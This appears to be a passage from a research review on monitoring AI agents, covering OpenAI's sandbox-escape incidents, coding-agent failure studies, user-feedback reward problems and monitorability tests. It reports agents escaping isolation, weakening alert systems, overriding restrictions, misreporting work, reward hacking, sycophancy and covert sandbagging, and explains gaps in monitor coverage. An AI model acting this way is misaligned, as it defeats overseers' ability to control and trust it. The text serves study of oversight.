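In one published case, a model found a way to reach the internet during a training run in September, from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened the isolation.

This single success is better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show how many similar events the monitors missed, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates. The alert also came after the model had reached the internet. A refund agent that pays a customer every ten seconds could make 108 payments in 18 minutes, so the shop would still need a gate on large or unusual refunds.

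The September case also occurred in the only kind of work for which OpenAI's alerts can reach someone at any hour. Because of false alarms, urgent alerts about most other work reach staff only during office hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. A promise to send a case to people within 30 minutes, like the one in March, therefore doesn't mean that anyone will read it that soon.

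In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the real break-in. But the incident began in an evaluation, and alerts for evaluations are limited to office hours. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week, and an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. A break-in could therefore happen over a weekend before anyone responded, unless the system paused the work automatically. Some critical alerts already trigger such a pause, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

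Round-the-clock cover is expensive even for a small team, because keeping one person available for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays or illness. The refund shop's two-stage check produces only about 26 hours of reviewing a month, so the shop would spend far more on paying people to wait for alerts than on having them read the flagged sessions. An automatic pause at night, with staff reviewing the cases in the morning, would suit most refunds better.

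### What programmers object to

OpenAI's staff may use agents in unusual ways, and the company warns that findings from internal use may not generalise. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a wider group in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collecting 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects. Some developers used agents inside a code editor, and others used them from the command line.

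The researchers counted misalignment only when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded these episodes with quotations as evidence. A second pass by the same model checked whether the evidence supported each record. It kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records and rejected the other 46%. In some rejected records, the first pass had flagged behaviour as misaligned by its own judgement, though the developer hadn't minded. In others, it had faulted the agent even though the log was missing relevant information.

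Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them to be real. They also rated how completely the method had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, averaging 1.77 out of 2. The study covered only objections visible in the chat, so these figures exclude faults that developers fixed without comment or never noticed.

An episode could have more than one type of failure, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

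| Type of failure | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed a problem in the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
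| Made an error in a command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The most common failure resembles one OpenAI found, in which agents override restrictions to finish a task. Many cases were mundane, such as agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Misreported work also misled judges in the benchmarks, and a live monitor that accepts the agent's summary would miss much of it.

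Forgetting earlier instructions explained only 4.3% of the episodes, while 36.5% involved a clear instruction that the agent didn't follow. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's experience with long runs, because the typical session in this study contained three to five messages from the developer, which left less to forget. The judge's labels for causes also matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

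Most of the damage was minor. In 90.5% of episodes the agent made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, and in 8.4% it did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved system damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleted work or an unauthorised software release. That is about one in every 1,900 sessions, but the count is uncertain because the judge's severity labels agreed with the experts' only 64% of the time. Mislabelling even a small share of the 16,118 episodes could change the count by more than 11.

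Developers may also have helped keep the damage low. Fewer than one episode in ten was visibly resolved within the session. In 91.5% of those resolved, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. When people delegate longer tasks, they have fewer chances to object before the damage is done. Among the episodes that damaged a system, 7.8% of the command-line cases affected something outside the project, compared with 1.6% of the editor cases.

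Bad sessions also tended to follow one another. When a session had at least one episode, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. A monitor with limited capacity could use this to decide which sessions to read next. The pattern may partly reflect some developers complaining more readily than others, so it is better evidence of where developers are likely to object than of where agents perform worst.

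Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, but broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of them. Agents may be improving at writing code faster than at following instructions or reporting honestly. The researchers suggest that training rewards could be one reason, since passing a test is easier to measure than respecting a developer's wishes. The mix of tools and tasks in the sessions also changed over time, so the trend can't establish the cause.

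Tang and colleagues propose running their method continuously on live sessions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a related approach at OpenAI, in which reasoning models check users' responses for signs of unknown failures. For the refund shop, a message such as "I never agreed to that" would be a useful flag, but a customer who receives too large a refund is unlikely to object.

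### Is monitoring at scale feasible?

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators and developers are relying on monitoring that most companies don't have. Their example is a bank whose agents check customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. Even a bank willing to pay may not be able to assemble the record, because different companies hold parts of it and don't share them.

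OpenAI's coverage doesn't refute this argument, because OpenAI owns the agent, the monitor, the computers and most of the records, and can read the model's internal activity. A bank or shop that rents an agent may receive only the final messages and the calls to its own tools.

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than they first appear. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which detect policy violations in a model's output, once added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% with a staged check like Agent-Sentry's. If the light check costs c, the full check costs d and the system sends a fraction f of traffic to the full check, the average extra cost is

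c + f × d

Suppose the light check adds 0.5% to the agent's running cost, the full check adds 20%, and 5% of the traffic also needs the full check. The average extra cost is then 1.5%. Sending a random 5% of the remaining traffic to the full check raises it to about 2.5%, still far below 20%. However, OpenAI has to pay for the full check on the internal coding and training runs that skip its probes.

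Reviewing records after an incident can cost much more. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, and had notified more than 100 organisations. Complete logs made the search possible, and AI was doing part of the reading, but a month at that rate would still cost at least $15 million.

Human reviewers are harder to add than computers. Srikumar and Nguyen compare agent monitoring with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security centres report burnout, though the survey figure doesn't show that alerts are the cause. OpenAI's decision to restrict its own paging because of false alarms is more direct evidence that agent monitoring also produces too many alerts. A reviewer may also need specialist knowledge, for example to tell whether an agent turned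 down a loan applicant for a sound reason or a discriminatory one.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring agents according to risk. A company would watch an agent that approves loans far more closely than one that summarises meetings, and would record enough to reconstruct important decisions without keeping every step. They accept that restricting what agents can do also matters, but argue that restrictions protect only against failures someone has predicted. The Hugging Face incident supports both points, since OpenAI's isolation failed and no misalignment monitor was running as a backup.

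### Unclear limits of authority

Monitoring also requires a clear statement of what the agent may do. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University whom The Indian Express interviewed, calls the limit of an agent's authority the "delegated-autonomy boundary". Many organisations never write this boundary down, so their monitors compare behaviour with a vague idea of what is good. If a shop's refund tool rejects a payment and the agent offers store credit instead, the agent may be solving the customer's problem or exceeding its authority. No scorer can settle which it is until the shop has decided whether agents may offer credit.

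The boundary can also move without anyone deciding to move it. An agent may gain access to one more tool each month, until it can do far more than anyone approved. Arora expects monitors to miss such gradual changes, as well as slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic and cooperation between agents that each look harmless on their own. When agents from different companies deal with each other, each company may have only part of the record.

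A check can fail at several points even when the boundary is clear. METR has described a simple gate in which one AI system reviews each action that another proposes, and pauses the run for a person to review if the action looks harmful. METR points out that a harmful action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, go undetected or be approved by the human reviewer by mistake. If the gate avoids each of these four failures 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of harmful actions.

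The monitoring system also needs protection. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reported that agents at OpenAI had weakened the company's monitoring system during ordinary coding work.

### Where a reward model might fit

None of these accounts describes a preference-trained reward model working as a live monitor. OpenAI uses probes and language models, Tang and colleagues used a prompted judge on old records, and Anthropic's classifiers screen for policy violations. Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, but it is a plan and reports no monitoring results. Srikumar and Nguyen cite it for its warning that oversight will become increasingly costly.

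The lessons about coverage, sampling and staffing would also apply to a reward model. With a lenient threshold, it could replace the probes in the first layer, and it wouldn't need access to the agent's internal activity.

A reward model would be less suited to the job OpenAI gave its trajectory monitor in July, because reward models that output only a number did little better than chance on the longest runs in Plan-RewardBench. It would be more promising to try one on the shop's refund conversations, which are mostly much shorter.

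## Cases in which user feedback misled developers

A reward model for refund conversations would need fresh human judgements for as long as it ran. Staff take about five minutes to review a session, while customers rate conversations for free. Training on ratings of single conversations also reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) split up the pairs in a public comparison dataset and kept one response from each, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on pairs in the usual way.

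Whether users approve of the right things is a harder question. OpenAI, Meta, Cursor and Anthropic have all published relevant accounts, but only Cursor's is about an agent that uses tools. The other three are about chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to how ChatGPT remembers users, and an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the ratings seemed worth using because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

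The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, and no release test measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

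The A/B test was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs ratings. If users approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which then scores better in a test based on their ratings. A held-out scorer would have needed a different source of judgement, and the closest thing OpenAI had was the testers' unease.

OpenAI had completed the release by Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

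OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, three days later, was more cautious. It said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.2 lower than a frank one, and a second reward based on user ratings scores it 0.5 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.06 lower overall. At 70%, it scores 0.01 higher, and training begins to favour flattery.

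The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified it, and that memory had made it worse in some cases. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's prompt and said it told the model to match the user's "vibe". Neither of OpenAI's posts describes an experiment that removed only the ratings.

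OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may be difficult because Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, are much harder to predict from its replies.

### Meta's Love reactions

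Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, called a Love, and do so for about one message in 1,000. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the probability that a message would get one. Messages with a Love made up 10% of the training examples, 100 times their real share. Without a correction for this, a message that scores 50% would have less than a 1% chance of getting a Love.

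The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the model's average score and the change in Love reactions when real users tried each version. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.99. The researchers proposed using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

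None of those ten versions had been trained directly for Loves. Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted Loves, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of a Love | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in real Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
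| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model still predicted Loves fairly well after the chatbot had trained on its scores. It predicted increases of 18% and 33%, both within the uncertainty ranges of the real increases. Those ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one person may have sent many. The problem was that the chatbot could get more Loves without giving better help.

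Users often give a Love at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the chatbot said goodbye more often. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered several gibberish messages with repeated farewells. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is causal Goodhart, as when a shop tells its agent to ask customers for a thank-you.

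The farewells explain little of the gain, however. If "bye" doubles a message's chance of a Love, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase Loves by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues found throughout the replies, so a monitor that checked only for repeated goodbyes would have missed most of the change. Some users may have wanted the cheerful tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

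Han and colleagues report a helpfulness loss of 4% for the lower weight and 16% for the higher one. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model and has no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the 16% loss to about 2%. The difference of 0.25 points is more informative. On the usual Bradley–Terry scale, it means people would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time.

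The Love model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely love a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. A shop whose agent handles refunds would have the same problem with customers whose claims the agent correctly rejects.

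### Cursor's live training

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, the agent built into its code editor, on customers' real work. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for signs of decline. It can release a new version every five hours. Because the feedback is so recent, Cursor mostly avoids fitting a reward to an older agent's behaviour.

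Many of the signals come from what users do, so collecting them doesn't require users to press a rating button. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or uncertainty ranges for these small changes.

Cursor also reports two reward hacks. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, such as badly formed requests to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer received no penalty for them. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

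The second hack was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Asking is often appropriate, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

A hack like this can make a success rate look better. Suppose users make 100 requests, of which 80 are routine and 20 are risky. They keep 90% of the routine edits and 40% of the risky ones, or 80 edits in all. If the agent instead answers every risky request with a question, it makes only the 80 routine edits, and users keep 72 of them. The share they keep rises from 80% to 90%, but they get eight fewer useful edits.

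Doing less can also be an improvement. Cursor had earlier used live feedback to train Tab, which suggests code as the user types. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer unwanted ones to interrupt them. Developers need to track both the number and the rate of successes.

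Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. An agent can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or calculates rewards. But while a simulated test records a higher score when the agent cheats, real users notice that their work isn't done. The researchers therefore see each attempted hack as a way to find a flaw in the system.

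Cursor's argument holds only if somebody detects the hack. Cursor says its own monitoring revealed the excessive questions, and a user who gets a sensible-looking question has little reason to complain. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but neither of these rewards did until Cursor corrected it.

### Approval and loss of autonomy

Users can also approve of something that harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether conversations with Anthropic's Claude could leave people with false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. For example, Claude might agree that a user was the target of a conspiracy, or write a break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

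A prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model filtered out irrelevant ones. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

The researchers compared these risks with user approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have adopted value judgements or taken actions that weren't really their own, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings.

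The lower ratings are partly a product of the method, because the judge identified many of those cases from expressions of regret. Someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to rate the conversation highly. The result still suggests that ratings collected before people act will miss some harm. Later ratings may also miss false beliefs, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong.

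The comparison can't show that people preferred the risky replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated other replies. The judge's labels are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference-trained reward model, which is the most direct evidence about the kind of scorer a shop might use. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited replies likely to reduce a user's autonomy, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to choose the best. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more responses barely changed how likely the chosen ones were to reduce autonomy. The reward model therefore didn't favour such replies in the way users appeared to, but as a check it would have given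 almost no warning of them.

Whether it should have is debatable. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks Claude to decide what to do next. The reward model gave 0.84 to a reply that ordered the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. Many people would want the first reply, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a real wish to defer. Predicting preferences more accurately wouldn't settle whether a developer should satisfy that wish.

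### Why approval goes wrong

Users usually approve an agent's work before they know the consequences. A customer may give a thumbs-up when the refund agent says the money is on its way, then find out a week later that the payment failed. OpenAI's phrase "short-term feedback" describes the same weakness.

Users also choose whether to give ratings. Anthropic notes that those who do may differ from other users and tend to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. As a model makes fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to report, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why risky conversations became more common in their rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025.

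The agent can influence both what people think and whether they give feedback. Suppose 90,000 of the shop's 100,000 customers are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied customers and 5% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The shop receives 900 positive ratings and 500 negative ones, so its approval rate is 64%, even though 90% of its customers are satisfied. If the agent starts asking for a thumbs-up whenever a conversation has gone well, twice as many satisfied customers may respond. Approval then rises to 78%, although the service hasn't improved.

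Measuring behaviour, as Cursor does, reduces self-selection because it doesn't depend on people volunteering a rating. But the agent can still influence the result, as the clarifying questions showed.

### A mistaken signal or too much pressure

A feedback signal may be wrong from the start, or it may be useful until training optimises for it too strongly. The thumbs ratings in the Claude study seem to have been a poor measure of autonomy from the start, because users rated riskier conversations more highly even though the researchers weren't using the ratings for training. Claude's earlier training on human feedback may still have shaped those conversations, so the effect of optimisation can't be ruled out entirely. Cursor's signals were reasonable, but its software converted them into rewards badly.

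The other two cases are mixed. OpenAI considered thumbs ratings useful but said they sometimes favour agreeable answers, and then gave them enough influence to weaken a better signal. At Meta, more than half of the total increase in messages containing "bye" had already happened at the lower weight, although that weight looked like a sensible compromise and Han and colleagues saw no repeated farewells there, so there was no clear point at which the signal became harmful.

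To investigate which problem it has, the shop can ask staff to judge a random sample of highly rated and poorly rated conversations from before the ratings affected the agent, without seeing the ratings. If the highly rated conversations are no better, the ratings are a poor measure of quality, and giving them less weight will only limit the damage. If they are better, but the difference disappears in conversations after training, the shop has probably trained the agent too heavily on the ratings. It could then reduce their weight, or follow Han and colleagues' suggestion of rewarding approval only when a separate helpfulness score is high enough.

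A monitor whose scores never affect the agent avoids the second problem but not the first. If customers like being overpaid, a monitor trained on their ratings will give overpayments higher scores from the start.

### What live feedback can still catch

Live use also exposed the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI's tests hadn't measured sycophancy, but within two days of the full release, user feedback and other signals had shown that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI didn't say whether ratings, written complaints or something else revealed it. The company also learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

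Cursor uses live feedback because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. The customer-service experiments that replaced simulated customers with real people support this. Even a biased rating contains some information about what real people wanted.

The four accounts show that user feedback can mislead developers, and Cursor's shows exactly how, but they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI was explaining a public failure, while Meta and Cursor were presenting methods they wanted to develop further. A company that didn't notice its ratings were misleading couldn't have reported the problem. Outsiders can't check most of the data, and Meta removed the numbers from its chart of predicted and actual Love reactions. None of the four companies reported using the feedback to stop or flag individual actions, so the evidence about a live check is indirect.

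The shop can collect better feedback than a thumbs-up button provides. A week after the conversation, when the money should have arrived, it could write to a random sample of customers, including those who were refused a refund. A system separate from the agent should send the message, so that the agent can't choose whom to ask or how to phrase the request. The message should ask about facts the customer knows, such as "Did you agree to this refund?" and "Has the money arrived?" The shop would still need its payment records to find customers who received too much. It should also phone some of the customers who don't reply to the message, in case their answers would have been different.

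## How a continuous check is itself tested

The refund shop can count how many of its flagged sessions are bad, but it can't count the bad sessions its check missed. To estimate those, it needs sessions whose faults it knows from another source. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would. Those monitors are activation probes and prompted language models, but the same methods would work on a preference-trained reward model, because they require only the scorer's output and a trustworthy verdict on each session.

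### Replaying old failures

In a replay, developers run a known failure again with the new check in place. They can give the scorer a recording of what the agent did, or they can rebuild the original situation and let the agent act again.

OpenAI tested its new system by replaying the behaviour it had recorded from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached any outside service, The Tribune reports. The replay supports the timing of the alarm but not the prediction about staff, because it didn't test how they would respond. OpenAI concedes in its technical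 report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and the new system's alarm would also have depended on someone acting on it.

The result is weak evidence about other incidents. OpenAI expanded the system after this one, so its engineers knew what they had to catch, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A single incident would prove little even if the engineers had never seen it. A check with recall R catches all of n independent incidents with probability Rⁿ. The lowest recall that would do so at least 5% of the time is

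R = 0.05^(1/n)

This is 5% for one incident and 74% for ten. A check that misses one bad case in four could therefore still get a perfect score on ten incidents.

If the shop has records of 40 unconfirmed refunds, it could build the check with the 25 oldest and test it on the 15 newest. Catching 12 of those 15 would suggest a recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%. The shop should also replay several thousand ordinary sessions, because a check that flags every session would catch every failure.

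OpenAI tested new safeguards for its long-horizon model by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and letting it act again. They caught considerably more misbehavior than the old safeguards, and OpenAI rated every miss low severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines running under its user's name and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Only luck prevented damage there, so it would be fairer to rate that miss by what the command could have done.

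When the model is allowed to act again, it may not repeat the bad action, either by chance or because the rebuilt situation differs from the original, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. If the shop reruns 50 old failures, the agent might repeat the fault in only 20. If the check flags 18 of those 20, its recall is 90%. Dividing 18 by all 50 runs would give 36%, while counting every run without an undetected fault as a success would give 96%.

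OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt people less. Such tuning can lower recall, so developers should run the replay again after each change.

### Tests built from past incidents

A replay covers one exact case, but the next failure will differ in its details. Developers can instead turn an incident into a family of test cases. In the shop's earlier failure, a rule counted "OK, so how does this work?" as a confirmation. Staff could write 100 variations with other products, amounts and wordings. The customer would agree to the refund in half of them and only sound agreeable in the other half. Comparing the check's results on the two halves would show whether it can tell the difference or just reacts to the word "OK".

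OpenAI built tests like this from its long-horizon model's failures and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It gives no figures, but the finding suggests that results on the tests reflect how the model behaves outside them. Once a team has tuned a check on such tests, though, it needs new ones to measure the check's recall.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in live use. A test may therefore rank two agents correctly but misstate how often each one misbehaves.

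To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI also takes conversations from actual use and has different models continue them from the same point, while another language model simulates the tools' responses. The shop could do this whenever it replaces its agent, to check whether the reward model still catches the new agent's faults. Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal that the conversation is a test.

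### Auditing sessions that raised no alarm

Replays and incident-based tests start from failures that somebody has already noticed. In an audit, people read a random sample of the sessions that the check didn't flag, so they can find other failures.

Suppose the shop's check has processed 1,000,000 sessions and flagged 5,000, of which 400 are truly bad. Staff read 10,000 of the remaining 995,000 at random and find 4 more bad ones. The estimated number of missed sessions is

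4 / 10,000 × 995,000 = 398

and the estimated recall is 400 / (400 + 398), or about 50%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only four cases. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1.1 to 10.2 bad sessions per 10,000. At the lower limit, the check would have missed 108 bad sessions, for a recall of 79%. At the upper limit, it would have missed 1,019, for a recall of 28%. At five minutes a session, staff would have spent 833 hours reading, and the shop still wouldn't know whether its check catches most bad sessions.

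Even if staff found no bad sessions in the sample, the check could still be missing some. If 3 in every 10,000 unflagged sessions were bad, a sample of 10,000 would contain no bad ones about 5% of the time. The shop could therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the check missed at most about 298 bad sessions, which puts recall at 57% or higher. To show a recall of at least 90%, the shop would have to show that the check missed at most 44. Staff would need to read about 65,000 unflagged sessions without finding a bad one, which would take more than 5,400 hours.

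This arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, admitted in March 2026 that it couldn't yet confidently measure how often its monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming.

Reviewers' mistakes can also distort an audit. If reviewers wrongly call one good session in 1,000 bad, they will report about 10 imaginary faults in the sample, more than the 4 real ones, so a second person should check every fault they find. Overlooked faults distort the recall estimate less if reviewers miss the same share in flagged and unflagged sessions, because the error then cancels out of the ratio. But reviewers expect faults in flagged sessions and may look harder for them, which would make recall seem too high.

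The shop could learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily from sessions that nearly triggered an alarm, where misses are probably more common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It would still have to read some of the best-scoring sessions, since a fault that the reward model never learned to penalise could appear at any score.

An audit of sessions that passed the check also misses sessions that never reached it. Outside testers estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could review only 75% to 94% of the internal activity of agents built on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

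### Monitorability tests

Even a good scorer will miss a fault that doesn't show in the evidence it receives. Monitorability tests measure how much an agent's chain of thought reveals. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the tests that OpenAI uses. A monitor can fail because the reasoning leaves out relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. But the reasoning doesn't have to include every step. For example, a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow a long multiplication that skips that step.

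Some of the tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's answer. Others check whether the monitor can work out how the model reached its answer, or whether the result has a certain property. The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

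A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, which it reaches by flagging half the cases.

Two monitors with the same score can create different amounts of work. A monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate also scores 0.72. If 100 of 100,000 sessions are bad, it raises 19,980 false alarms, while the monitor with the 10% rate raises 9,990.

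Tests that add a hint to the prompt need to account for wrong answers the model might have given without it. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% of runs with it. The hint accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points, or 60% of those wrong answers in the runs that included it. A fair test doesn't require the monitor to find the hint's influence in the other 40%.

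Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with a change, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. If the change does nothing, the difference will still be positive about half the time by chance, and the researchers used to keep every problem with a positive difference. They now use 18 runs from each group to decide whether to keep a problem, and the other 12 to calculate its score. They keep a problem only if the difference is more than 1.96 times its standard error. For example, if 3 of 18 runs without the hint give wrong answers, at least 9 of 18 runs with it must also be wrong. A problem that passes this filter by chance is unlikely to show as large a difference in the remaining runs.

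This correction removed a misleading drop in the monitorability score on a test of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) during one training run. The change to the prompt had almost stopped affecting the model's answers, so the score mostly reflected chance. Under the new method, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few for OpenAI to report a score.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

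OpenAI reported a more serious decline in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety document for the release, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI had published its correction for chance results more than four months earlier, so the same mistake is less likely to explain this decline.

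Monitors that also read tool calls and their results did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI uses a monitor of this kind on Astra in operation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, but shorter reasoning can't explain the whole decline, because monitors did worse on Astra even at similar lengths. The earlier study also found that monitors did far worse with only actions and outputs than with the chain of thought, so they could become much less effective if the reasoning becomes less informative.

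The system card also reports how often each model could control its reasoning when told to, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking managed it 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI found limits to this control. When it had Astra solve an unrelated maths problem during another task, a monitor instructed to look for irrelevant maths always detected it. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. In the sandbagging test, OpenAI had told Astra to hide what it was doing, so the result reflects the model's ability to sandbag covertly, not how often it does so.

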